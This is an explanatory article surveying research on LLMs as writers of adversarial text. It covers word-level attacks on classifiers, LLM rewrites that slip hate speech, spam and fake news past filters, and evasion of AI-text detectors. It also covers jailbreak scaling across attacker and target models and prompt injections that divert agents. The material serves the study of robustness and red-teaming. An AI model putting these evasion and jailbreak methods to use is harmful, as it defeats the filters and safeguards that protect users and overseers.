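# Do more capable language models write better adversarial text, and how could they be misused as attackers?

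## What is adversarial text, and what would it mean for a language model to be good at writing it?

Adversarial text is text written or altered to make an AI system that reads it commit an error the writer wants. For example, the system may mislabel a film review, help with a request it should have refused, or follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a document. For years people produced such text by hand or with purpose-built search programs. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also produce it, since they are built to write fluent text on request. How good they are at it depends a good deal on what counts as an error, who judges whether one occurred, and how many tries the writer gets.

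The idea of adversarial text comes from image recognition. An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change a classifier's answer by adjusting pixels too slightly for a person to notice (recounted in Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*). Szegedy's team named such inputs adversarial examples, and within a few years other researchers had applied the idea to text.

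Write F for the classifier, x for a text that F labels correctly as y, and x' for the altered version. Then x' is an adversarial example if

F(x) = y, F(x') ≠ y, and Sim(x, x') ≥ ε,

where Sim scores how alike the two texts are in meaning and ε is the lowest score the experimenter will accept. This is close to the definition that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, use. The last condition stands in for something no formula captures, namely that a human reader would still give x' the label y. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, write x' = x + Δx instead and cap the size of Δx. That notation suits images, where one can add a small number to a pixel. Nobody can add 0.01 to the word "dull".

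### Why text is harder than images

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, name two difficulties with adversarial text. The first is that words are discrete, so a reader can see which one a sentence contains. The second is that the altered text must keep its original meaning, which a small edit can change. Replacing "good" with "bad" in their example, "the food was good", leaves the sentence grammatical, but a classifier that then answers "negative" is correct. Even one character can change the meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites experiments in which changing one character turned a word into a different word, and the image generator drew a different object.

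*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore drops the requirement that the change be indistinguishable and proposes four constraints instead. The altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original letter by letter, and not look tampered with. Which constraints apply depends on the purpose. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while people who share pirated PDFs know the file has been altered and don't mind. In "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", changing the season changes the meaning, and changing the opening to "Am I gonna compare thee" makes the line look tampered with. In one of the paper's successful examples, changing "film" to "films" in a hostile review moved a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, from "negative"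 to "positive".

### Characters, words and whole sentences

Edits come at three levels. A character edit misspells a word in a way that a person easily corrects but the classifier does not recognise. A word edit replaces, adds or removes words. A sentence edit rephrases the whole sentence.

Suppose a review contains the word "terrible", and someone changes the letter l to the digit 1, giving "terrib1e". The usual measure of such a change is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Here it is 1. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, who had public LLMs alter posts so that a hate-speech classifier would miss them, also report a distance ratio, which sets the distance against the combined length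 of the two strings:

ratio = 1 − distance / (length of one + length of the other) = 1 − 1/(8 + 8) = 1 − 1/16 = 93.75%.

Both numbers measure only spelling. "Terrific" is three edits from "terrible" (a ratio of 81.25%) and means the opposite, while "awful" is seven edits from "terrible" (about 46%) and means nearly the same. A high ratio also allows more edits than it seems to, because the denominator is the combined length of both strings. For two texts of equal length, a ratio of 90% means edits to a fifth of the characters.

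Whether a character edit such as "terrib1e" works depends on the classifier, and a spelling checker can often undo it. People also notice character edits easily, so *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) covers only word edits.

### How the older programs chose their words

TextFooler, a program that Jin and colleagues published in 2019, attacks text classifiers with black-box access, meaning it can use the classifier's outputs and confidence scores but not its internals. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its gradients, which show directly which parts of the input affect the output most. Without gradients, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the classifier's confidence falls. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms, discards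 those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic score, and tries the rest. If one of them changes the classifier's label, the program stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word.

On film reviews of about 20 words, this attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing roughly one word in six, and it queried the classifier 166 times per review. Reviews of around 215 words needed 1,134 queries each.

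BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan's program, uses a language model instead of a thesaurus to choose words. It blanks out a word or opens a gap beside one, then fills the gap with a word BERT predicts. BERT's predictions depend on the surrounding sentence, so the new words fit. On short film reviews, the version that both replaces and inserts words cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.28% to 19.21%. TextFooler cut it to 30.74% in the same test.

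But a word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning. Wang and colleagues show BAE turning "this silly film" into "this wonderful film", which is the "good" to "bad" problem again. To find out how common this is, Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to judge reviews altered by nine word-level programs. The participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original's. Ordinary disagreement explains only part of this, since they also mislabelled about 11% of unaltered reviews. They recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. Studies disagree about individual programs. These participants labelled BAE's texts as intended only 55.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and TextFooler's 85.9% of the time. Garg and Ramakrishnan, with three annotators, had found 84 to 85% for the version of BAE that only replaces words and slightly less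 for TextFooler.

When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until they matched human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Many of the older programs' successes therefore seem to have been texts whose meaning had changed or that no longer read like normal English. One would expect an LLM to help with both problems.

### What an LLM does differently

A modest use of an LLM is to find better synonyms. Wang and colleagues kept the two steps of older attacks, ranking words and then replacing them, but asked ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese LLM, for synonyms that would suit the sentence. On 500 short film reviews, under the same constraints, their method succeeded 25.5% of the time, more often than BAE (16.2%) but less often than TextFooler (31.4%). Its texts were much better, though. Two evaluators gave 89.1% of them the original label, nearly the rate for unaltered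 reviews (90.2%), and suspected that a computer was involved in 13.0%, against 56.5% for TextFooler. Two evaluators is not many, but their taste alone probably does not explain a gap that large.

An LLM can also work without the word-by-word procedure. Struppek and colleagues described the task to their models in general terms, showed them their earlier attempts with the classifier's scores, and let them choose the edits. Unlike TextFooler, which can only swap synonyms, a model in this set-up can try one kind of change, then switch to another based on the score.

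Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, went further and had an LLM rewrite whole sentences. Their targets were four fact-checking systems, which look up evidence for a claim before judging it true or false. One LLM agent rewrote the claim without changing what it asserted, and a second revised the first one's instructions. The agents saw only a yes or no from the target and had at most ten tries per claim. The rewrites succeeded 19.95 to 40.34% of the time against the modern, LLM-based systems. Older word-level programs, including TextFooler, succeeded at most 3.90% of the time.

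That comparison somewhat favors the LLM, and Bethany and colleagues call it asymmetric. The word-level programs need confidence scores, which these targets do not provide, so the researchers had to run the programs on substitute models and transfer the results to the targets. Still, being able to work from only a yes or no is an advantage, because many deployed systems reveal nothing more.

### Three kinds of target

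All the targets so far have been classifiers or systems that behave like one. An LLM can also classify text, and for this case *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) still defines adversarial text as an altered sentence that the LLM labels wrongly even though its meaning is unchanged.

The second kind of target is a chat model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a user input that gets such a model to help anyway. The attacker does not need to stay close to an original text and can write anything, as long as the model's answer actually contains the help. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that attacks on classifiers aim to cause misclassification, while a main aim of attacks on models that generate text is to produce output that violates the developer's policy.

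The third kind is an agent, an LLM that can use tools such as a calendar or a mailbox and that reads material from strangers while it works. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party has placed in that material to divert the agent from its user's task. The user is the victim of the attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a test scenario from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The booking tool's reply contains planted text, and the attack succeeds if the agent then records a set of blood-pressure readings that the user didn't ask for.

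Kurakin and colleagues treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as fundamentally different problems, and success at one kind of attack may not carry over to another. A jailbreak has to overcome what the model has learned about harmful requests. An injection can ask for something harmless, like the blood-pressure entry, so training against harm gives little protection. The defense depends on whether the agent can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. A rewrite that deceives a plain classifier may still fail against a fact-checker, because it has to get past both the search for evidence and the comparison of the claim with that evidence.

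Even within prompt injection, results vary with the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares injections that pursue a fixed, unrelated goal with injections whose goal is close to the agent's existing task. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, 0.8% of the fixed-goal injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the first attempt, compared with 13.7% of those that steered it towards a wrong result close to its task. On a set of language tasks, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant to injections seeking wrong results and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the most resistant to those seeking harmful ones, so the ranking of models depended on which kind of goal was tested.

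### Counting successes

Experiments with adversarial text have three roles, which *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) sets out for jailbreaks. The attacker is the model that writes the text, the target is the system it attacks, and the judge decides whether the attack worked. The judge can be another LLM or a fixed rule. When the target classifies film reviews, the rule only has to check whether the label changed. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more when judging a chat model's answer or an agent's behaviour. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection, the share of compromised runs was 19.6% with an LLM judge and 15.4% with a rule.

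The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack worked. Some researchers instead report the attack resistance rate (ARR), which is 100% minus the ASR. Neither rate means much without the query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may try its text on the target. Bethany and colleagues allowed ten tries per case, Panfilov and colleagues up to 25, and Kurakin and colleagues 320. The notation ASR@k includes the budget. It is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts worked, and ARR@k is the share that withstood all k.

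The number of attempts, k, greatly affects the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. The chance that all 25 attempts fail is 0.95 to the power 25, or about 0.28, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72%. An evaluation of the same attacker against the same target could therefore accurately report an ASR of 5% with k = 1 or about 72% with k = 25.

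Real attempts are not independent, because cases differ in difficulty, so the 72% is best read as an illustration. If the 5% came from one case in twenty that always breaks and nineteen that never do, ASR@25 would still be 5%. The figures in *On Task, Off Track* mostly fall between that extreme and independence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a first-attempt rate of 13.7% would grow to 35.7% over three independent attempts, and the observed ASR@3 is 32.4%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, independence predicts 41.6% from a first-attempt rate of 16.4%, and the observed rate is 32.2%. According to earlier work cited by Panfilov and colleagues, jailbreak success over many attempts follows a power law, which can result from pooling many cases that each have their own fixed chance per attempt. An adaptive attacker, which revises its text after earlier failures, can also do better on later attempts than on the first.

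Even when two success rates use the same k, they may come from different test cases or judges. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are invalid for reasons like these.

### Four things "capability" can mean

People who say that a more capable model is a better attacker may mean any of four things. The obvious one is general ability, which Panfilov and colleagues measure by the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across academic subjects that doesn't test attacking.

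A model's willingness to write adversarial text is separate from its ability to write it well. GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused to take part in the hate-speech experiment, so Struppek and colleagues tested smaller models that complied. Counting the refusals as failures would have made GPT-4 look incompetent. To keep refusals from affecting their comparison, Panfilov and colleagues first retrained all their attacker models to stop refusing. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

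A model can also acquire the skill through training. Kurakin and colleagues describe work in which researchers train a small model by trial and error against a larger target, telling it only whether each attack succeeded. The resulting attacks transfer reasonably well to other targets but tend to resemble one another. A model trained this way may be a strong attacker but mediocre at everything else.

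Another component is the search software around the model, which stores past attempts, feeds back results and selects what to try next. Kurakin and colleagues run sixteen copies of a model in eight teams that share notes and a table of the best attempts so far. Researchers can measure how much this software adds by removing it. In the fact-checking study, the rewriting agent succeeded against 14.55 to 35.92% of claims on the modern systems without the second agent's revisions, and 19.95 to 40.34% with them. Most of the effect came from the rewriting, although the revisions added 10.24 percentage points on one of the most robust targets.

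A test of whether general ability makes models better attackers has to use models that all comply and have no special training, and give them the same search method and query budget. If a new model is tested with a new search method and the success rate rises, either could be the cause.

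## Can an ordinary public model write adversarial text without being trained for it?

In February 2024, Struppek and colleagues asked three public language models to get hateful posts past a filter, without training them for the task. The models succeeded often enough that the researchers concluded they have an "inherent capability" to write adversarial text. Later experiments with spam, fake news and lie detection also showed that ordinary models can do this. But the models in these experiments almost always get a prompt that explains the task, and usually feedback after each try. Few researchers have checked how well a much cruder attacker would do with the same help.

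### Three models against a hate-speech filter

The filter was a BERT-based classifier that scored each post from 0 to 1 and treated scores above 0.5 as hate speech. Struppek and colleagues took 643 hateful Twitter posts, which scored 0.79 on average, and gave them to three open-weight models: Mistral-7B, the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and OpenChat 3.5. The prompt defined adversarial text at the level of characters, gave general instructions such as keeping the meaning intact, and listed the earlier versions with their scores. The model wrote a new version, and a program scored it and added it to the list, repeating until the score fell below 0.5 or the model had made 50 updates.

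Each model did this with no limit on edits per update, and again with a cap of ten. If a version exceeded the cap, the program rejected it and prompted the model for another. The program stopped working on a post after 25 steps in a row without a valid version.

| Model | Cap on edits per update | Success rate | Average updates | Average edit distance | Average distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
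| Mistral-7B | none | 74.96% | 5.73 | 26.76 | 85.06% |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 69.83% | 4.28 | 14.11 | 89.84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | none | 90.51% | 4.30 | 27.68 | 77.68% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10 | 76.82% | 5.03 | 16.21 | 86.39% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | none | 96.73% | 6.57 | 55.32 | 49.60% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 10 | 45.41% | 6.28 | 14.30 | 86.27% |

OpenChat has the highest success rate of the three without the cap, but the lowest by a wide margin with it.

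OpenChat's average distance ratio without the cap, 49.60%, suggests why. Two texts of equal length can't have a ratio below 50%, because replacing every character is enough to turn one into the other, so this average means OpenChat often wrote something almost entirely new. The ratios vary widely, with a standard deviation of 37 points, so other texts stayed close to the original. In one published example, OpenChat turned an insult into a compliment and a request to be polite. The classifier correctly called the result harmless, so the rewrite hadn't fooled it. In another, Mixtral returned only the words "Prediction Score" and a number, apparently copied from the layout of the prompt, and the classifier gave that a very low score too.

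Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites reversed the meaning, and they consider Mistral-7B the most dependable of the three models. Their success rate can include these rewrites because it counts only the classifier's answer. The capped rates, 45 to 77%, are probably more accurate, but the cap applies to each update, so five updates could still change fifty characters. OpenChat's low rate may also partly reflect trouble keeping its edits small, since the program rejected every version that went over the limit.

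### When a model attacks itself

GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused the task. Struppek and colleagues expected both to show similar abilities with their safety training disabled, but didn't test this. Other experiments suggest that the refusals had to do with the subject of the text. Llama 2 wrote adversarial film reviews in *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023), and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, even rewrote hate speech in *From Insight to Exploit* (November 2025).

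In both of these studies, a model writes text meant to make that same model answer wrongly. PromptAttack, a method by Xu and colleagues, gives an LLM a sentence and its correct label, then prompts it to write a new version that has the same meaning but that the same LLM will label wrongly. The sentences come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. The prompt includes one of nine short editing instructions, and the model gets no feedback. An automatic filter then discards versions that change too many words or change the meaning too much.

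Averaged over the tasks, GPT-3.5 fooled itself on 42.54% of the sentences it had originally classified correctly, Llama2-7B on 50.82% and Llama2-13B on 63.20%. These figures are a form of ASR@9, with one attempt for each of nine instructions. Against GPT-3.5, the best single instruction worked 14.60% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also added five worked examples to each instruction, which raised GPT-3.5's rate to 48.34% but lowered Llama2-7B's to 40.08%. The examples had an arrow between the original and altered sentences, and Llama2-7B copied the arrow into its answers, which the filter rejected. For models at this level, the general ability to follow a prompt affects how well they attack.

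*From Insight to Exploit* later tested PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, using spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news instead of the GLUE tasks, and the attack succeeded only 0 to 1.15% of the time. The same study introduces a more elaborate attack, Dynamic Deceptor, which splits the work among copies of an LLM. One copy explains why the target gave the text its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text and a fourth checks that the rewrite preserves the meaning. The attack has access only to the target's label. If an attempt fails, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds.

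| Texts | Llama-3-70B against itself | GPT-4o against itself | GPT-4o against Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 63.54% | 51.51% | 53.13% |
| Spam (second dataset) | 61.28% | 47.36% | 47.81% |
| Hate speech | 98.88% | 96.81% | 93.10% |
| Toxic comments | 86.00% | 75.00% | 53.00% |
| Fake news | 100.00% | 65.48% | 60.87% |

Feedback explains only part of the improvement over PromptAttack, since a notable share of the attacks worked in the first round, before any feedback. The rest may come from explaining the target's label first and from being free to rewrite the whole text. A simpler version, in which one LLM follows fixed instructions, did about as well in several of the tests and cost $0.015 per text with GPT-4o instead of $0.070.

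These rates are probably too high as well. The researchers read the results and found that hateful and toxic messages had often become milder. Spam had lost its links and phone numbers, and some of the fake news contained invented scenarios. According to the paper, a spammer could put the links back, but they might then give the message away. The copy that checks meaning is also an LLM, and Llama-3-70B was lenient. With the simpler version of the attack, it gave high similarity scores to texts that kept only fragments of the original.

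### How well would random edits do?

Struppek and colleagues' table doesn't include a program that makes random edits and receives the same scores. Such a program could change a few characters, keep any change that lowered the score, and repeat this for 50 updates. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the success is due to the language model, the feedback, or a fragile classifier.

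If a blind edit had a 3% chance of getting a post past the filter, independently each time, it would succeed within 50 updates with probability 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. That is slightly better than Mixtral did with the cap. But the successful attempts would take about 19 updates on average, while the LLMs needed only four to seven, so the LLMs were probably not editing blindly. If the classifier relies on a few offensive words, though, a program that only misspelled those words might be just as quick.

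No study of LLM attackers seems to report exactly this baseline. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) comes closest. It compares several attacks on classifiers of propaganda, false claims, rumours and partisan news, including BERT-ATTACK, an older program that ranks words much as TextFooler does and, like BAE, takes its replacements from BERT. The researchers also built a version that replaces the ranking with a random order. Each attack could query the classifier up to 50 times per text.

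Against a BERT classifier, the original word-ranking program and the random-order version each changed the label of 34.62% of the propaganda sentences, which average 24 words. On claims with their evidence, about 41 words, the original succeeded 30.86% of the time and the random version 16.79%. On news articles of about 700 words, the random version succeeded 11.00% of the time and the original never did, because it used up its 50 queries while still ranking words. The researchers' own LLM-based attack, TREPAT, reached 38.70%, 44.44% and 18.50% on the same three tasks. The LLM helped on all three, but added only about four percentage points on the short sentences. Even the random version gets its replacement words from BERT, so a program that also chose replacements at random would presumably do worse.

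One of Xu and colleagues' nine instructions asked only for a short meaningless string at the end of the sentence, which takes no skill with language. These strings fooled GPT-3.5 13.70% of the time, more often than paraphrasing (9.57%) or synonyms (3.23%).

Crude edits can also become more effective with a larger search. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies such edits to a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a document is to a query. After adversarial training (training on attacks), the retriever looked much more robust under a small search of at most 128 steps than under a larger one, which ran for up to 512 steps and tried more candidates at each step. A fair comparison between an LLM and random edits would therefore need to give both the same number of queries, and preferably test several query limits.

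### Deliberate attack or ordinary style?

A different control is to have the model rewrite the text without knowing that it is attacking anything. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) included this control in a preregistered experiment, one whose analysis plan they published in advance. The target was a classifier trained to tell accounts of real events from invented ones, and it was right 78% of the time. The attackers, Llama 3.3 70B and people recruited online, had up to ten tries to make a true story look false or a false one look true, and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each try. The final analysis covers 278 attacks by the model and 223 by people.

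Llama made false stories pass as true in 90.6% of cases, compared with 52.7% for people. But it made true stories pass as false in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 52.2% for people.

Pfründer and colleagues then asked Llama to paraphrase the stories once, with no mention of truth or lies. The classifier labelled 35.4% of the paraphrased false stories as true. With the adversarial instructions, Llama's first attempts succeeded 53.8% of the time. Plain paraphrasing therefore accounts for about two thirds of the first-attempt rate, and the instructions added the other 18.4 percentage points. Some of the plain paraphrases' success may not be due to the rewriting, because the researchers used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second measurement.

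Llama's ordinary prose seems to resemble text that this classifier labels truthful. Whether the goal was to make a story look truthful or deceptive, Llama's rewrites became more complex, used fewer words about thinking, and scored higher on a measure of the sensory detail associated with real memories. People raised or lowered the last two depending on the goal. Bias in the classifier probably doesn't fully explain Llama's results, because people found it about equally easy to shift stories in either direction.

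Pfründer and colleagues think the model does not capture the statistical patterns in how lies are worded, possibly because developers train chat models to be honest. That is plausible, but they tested one classifier with one style of prompt, and a model shown examples of successful attacks might do better.

The word "inherent" is fair if it means only that nobody trained these models to attack, though they may have learned relevant skills from online text, where people often disguise swear words. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the model supplies the whole ability. The 18.4 points in this experiment are the clearest measurement of a deliberate effect, and the failure in the other direction shows that the effect can vanish when the goal goes against the model's usual style.

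### Do larger models do it better?

Some of the same experiments allow comparisons between attackers, but the self-attacks are hard to interpret because the attacker and the target change together. Llama2-13B's 63.20% against itself may mean that it writes better adversarial text than Llama2-7B, or that it is easier to fool.

Xu and colleagues partly separate the two by testing one model's texts on another. Llama2-7B's texts fooled GPT-3.5 38.15% of the time, while GPT-3.5's own texts, written without worked examples, fooled it 42.54% of the time. GPT-3.5's texts fooled Llama2-7B 64.91% of the time, while Llama2-7B's own texts fooled it 50.82% of the time. GPT-3.5, the more capable model, was the better attacker in both comparisons, although it had the benefit of worked examples in the second. The figures for Llama2-7B's texts against Llama2-13B are unusable because they are identical to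 Llama2-13B's results against itself, which looks like a copying error.

In the 2025 study, by contrast, Llama-3-70B fooled a Llama-3-70B target more often than GPT-4o did on all five datasets, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. Llama's lenient similarity check could account for this, and a model may also have an advantage against itself. *From Insight to Exploit* predicts that its attack will grow stronger as language models improve, but these results don't test that prediction.

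Struppek and colleagues' experiment allows a cleaner comparison, between Mixtral-8x7B and the smaller Mistral-7B. Both models come from the same developer and were tested against the same classifier with the same prompt. Mixtral succeeded more often both without the cap (90.51% against 74.96%) and with it (76.82% against 69.83%). With 643 posts, chance alone would rarely produce even the smaller gap. However, Mixtral also changed the posts more, so some of its lead may come from distorting them.

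Przybyła and colleagues made the most direct comparison of model sizes, testing six ordinary instruction-following models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their attack method, TREPAT, asks the model to rephrase a piece of the text and then splits the answer into separate changes. For instance, given "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent", Gemma 2B replaced "discontent" with "unease" and made two other changes. A search program then tries combinations of these changes on the classifier. The score in the table multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1, for whether the label changed, how similar the meaning is and how similar the spelling is. Scores are averaged over four classifiers, and the last column is the plain average of the other four columns.

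| Model | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Partisan news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.2297 | 0.3007 | 0.1377 | 0.1691 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.2119 | 0.2316 | 0.0960 | 0.1512 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3B | 0.2231 | 0.3062 | 0.1188 | 0.1548 | 0.201 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.2420 | 0.3036 | 0.1313 | 0.1408 | 0.204 |
| Llama 8B | 0.2366 | 0.3038 | 0.1011 | 0.1584 | 0.200 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.2542 | 0.3041 | 0.1285 | 0.1407 | 0.207 |

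The smallest model has the highest average and the best scores on the two tasks with long texts. Gemma 9B leads only on propaganda. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that no model dominates and that the differences are small.

This is evidence against a strong effect of size, but only for a narrow kind of attack. The LLM in TREPAT isn't told that there is a classifier, and the search program alone selects which changes to keep. The program also discards changes that alter too much of the text, which may hide weaker models' mistakes. A 1-billion-parameter model can supply synonyms and rephrasings about as well as the search requires.

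The LLM plays an equally small part in the synonym method of Wang and colleagues. On long film reviews, the method's success rate was 53.7%, compared with 76.0% for TextFooler under the same constraints and 36.4% for BAE. The three methods ranked in the same order on short reviews. So when a program plans the attack, a language model may not beat an older source of synonyms on success rate. General ability presumably matters more when the model has to plan the attack itself, as in the hate-speech experiment.

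Pfründer and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind and didn't find a simple trend either. Before choosing Llama 3.3 70B, they tried two newer models on the same task. Llama lowered the classifier's confidence in the original label by 38.58 percentage points on average, Gemma 4 31B by 30.72 and Qwen3 Next 80B by 27.33. But on true stories alone, Qwen3 Next lowered it by 17.08 points and the other two by fewer than ten. The models differ in size, age and developer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a newer model isn't automatically a better attacker.

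### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text are a special case, because they work by recognising an LLM's usual style. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that well-trained detectors often still recognise text after an ordinary LLM has paraphrased it, but that commercial detectors miss text from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. Training a model to be a useful assistant may therefore make it worse at evading detection, and a single scale of "capability" would not show this.

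*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) compares model families and sizes, but it first fine-tunes each model as a paraphraser, so the results don't measure what the models could do without that training. Training can make up for a model's small size. *AuthorMist* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model by trial and error against detectors, and the model consistently evaded them more often than Dipper, an existing paraphrasing model. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), paraphrasing guided by one detector's scores evaded a range of detectors more effectively than simple or repeated paraphrasing.

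No published study seems to have tested models that weren't trained to write adversarial text, from small ones up to the frontier models of 2026, against the same text classifier with the same query budget and a random-edit baseline. For jailbreaks, Panfilov and colleagues have compared a wide range of attackers under one procedure.

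## Do more capable models succeed more often as attackers?

When Panfilov and colleagues had language models try to jailbreak one another, the models with higher general ability succeeded more often. Success also depended on the target, and the researchers fitted a curve that predicts it from the difference between the attacker's and target's ability scores. The evidence that capability makes an attacker stronger is fairly good, but it is less clear that capability alone makes a target safer.

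### How the comparison worked

The study has 22 attackers and 29 targets. Pairing each attacker with each target gives 638 combinations, consistent with the "more than 600" that Panfilov and colleagues report. The test cases are 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing chat models. Success rates are given as ASR@25, the attack success rate with up to 25 attempts per request.

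The attackers followed published methods in which one LLM tries to persuade another to help, much as a human red-teamer would. The first version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs and two methods, PAIR and Crescendo. The February 2026 revision used four methods and changed "Scaling Laws" in the title to "Scaling Trends", which suits this kind of data better.

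The attackers were retrained not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill. This retraining requires access to a model's weights, so closed models could serve as targets but not as attackers. It also may not have worked equally well on every model, and any remaining tendency to refuse would make an attacker seem less skilled than it is.

The study tested each pair of attacker and target on 50 requests, so the result for any single pair is imprecise. If an attacker succeeds on 31% of the requests, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 44%. The averages and trends are more reliable because they draw on many pairs.

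### Better exam scores, better attacks

An attacker's average success rate across the targets rises almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam. Panfilov and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.88 in the introduction and above 0.84 in the results section. A rank correlation is 1 if ordering the models by exam score gives the same order as ranking them by attack success, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The lower figure also appears in the first version of the study, so it is probably a leftover, and 0.88 is probably the value for the revised data.

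The difference between the two figures hardly matters. If the 22 models were independent, a rank correlation of 0.88 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.95, which includes both figures. The true uncertainty is larger, because several models from one developer share training data and methods.

A correlation of 0.88 is high but allows exceptions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the model with the better exam score would also be the better attacker in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs. The correlation is therefore compatible with Pfründer and colleagues' finding that an older Llama model was better at disguising stories than two newer models.

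This result is harder to reconcile with the finding by Przybyła and colleagues that a model with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 9 billion. The most likely explanation is that a search program ran their attack, which left a more capable model less room to improve it.

A trend across existing models can't show that general ability is the cause. Models with high MMLU-Pro scores also tend to be newer and larger, and they follow long instructions more reliably. Any of these could make a model a better attacker. The cause matters little for predicting whether next year's open-weight model will be a stronger attacker than this year's, as long as these properties keep improving together. It would matter to a developer who hoped to make a model less useful to attackers by holding back one particular ability.

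### Is it persuasion?

Panfilov and colleagues looked for such an ability by splitting MMLU-Pro by subject. Attack success tracked scores on social-science questions more closely than those on STEM questions. They connected this with persuasion and concluded that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

Persuasive skill is a reasonable guess at the explanation, since in these attacks one model talks another into something, but the exam doesn't test it. The psychology and economics questions are multiple choice, and a model can know the research on persuasion without being able to persuade anyone. Scores in different subjects are also correlated, so a model that does well in psychology usually does well in physics too. With only 22 attackers, a few models changing places could alter which subject best predicts attack success.

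Another explanation is that the social-science score may predict attack success better than the STEM score because it is a cleaner measure of general language ability. Some developers train their models heavily on mathematics and code, which would raise a model's STEM score without improving its conversation much. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure persuasion directly and test whether it still predicts attack success among models with equal exam scores.

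### Why a better judge did not help

Jailbreak methods of this type often use a judge to score the target's answers during the attack, and the attacker can use the scores to decide what to change. A more capable attacker makes the attack stronger, but Panfilov and colleagues found that a more capable judge did not raise ASR@25.

Much of the reason is that ASR@25 counts an attack as a success if any of the 25 attempts works, whether or not the judge recognizes it. Suppose the seventh attempt succeeds, but the judge gives its highest score to the twelfth, which failed. ASR@25 counts this as a success, but it would be a failure if the attacker could submit only the answer its judge preferred. A better judge can therefore raise ASR@25 only by giving the attacker more useful feedback, and apparently the feedback was already good enough or the attackers couldn't make use of anything better.

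This supports the view that the attacker's own ability sets the limit in these experiments. Judges can still matter outside them, because a person who wants a correct answer to a technical question, but can't tell it from one that is only plausible, needs somebody or something to identify it.

### From two exam scores to a success rate

The results so far average over the targets. The second part of the study measures how success changes with the capability gap, the difference between the attacker's score and the target's.

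Simply subtracting one percentage from the other would be misleading. Going from 50% to 55% on an exam removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore first convert each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

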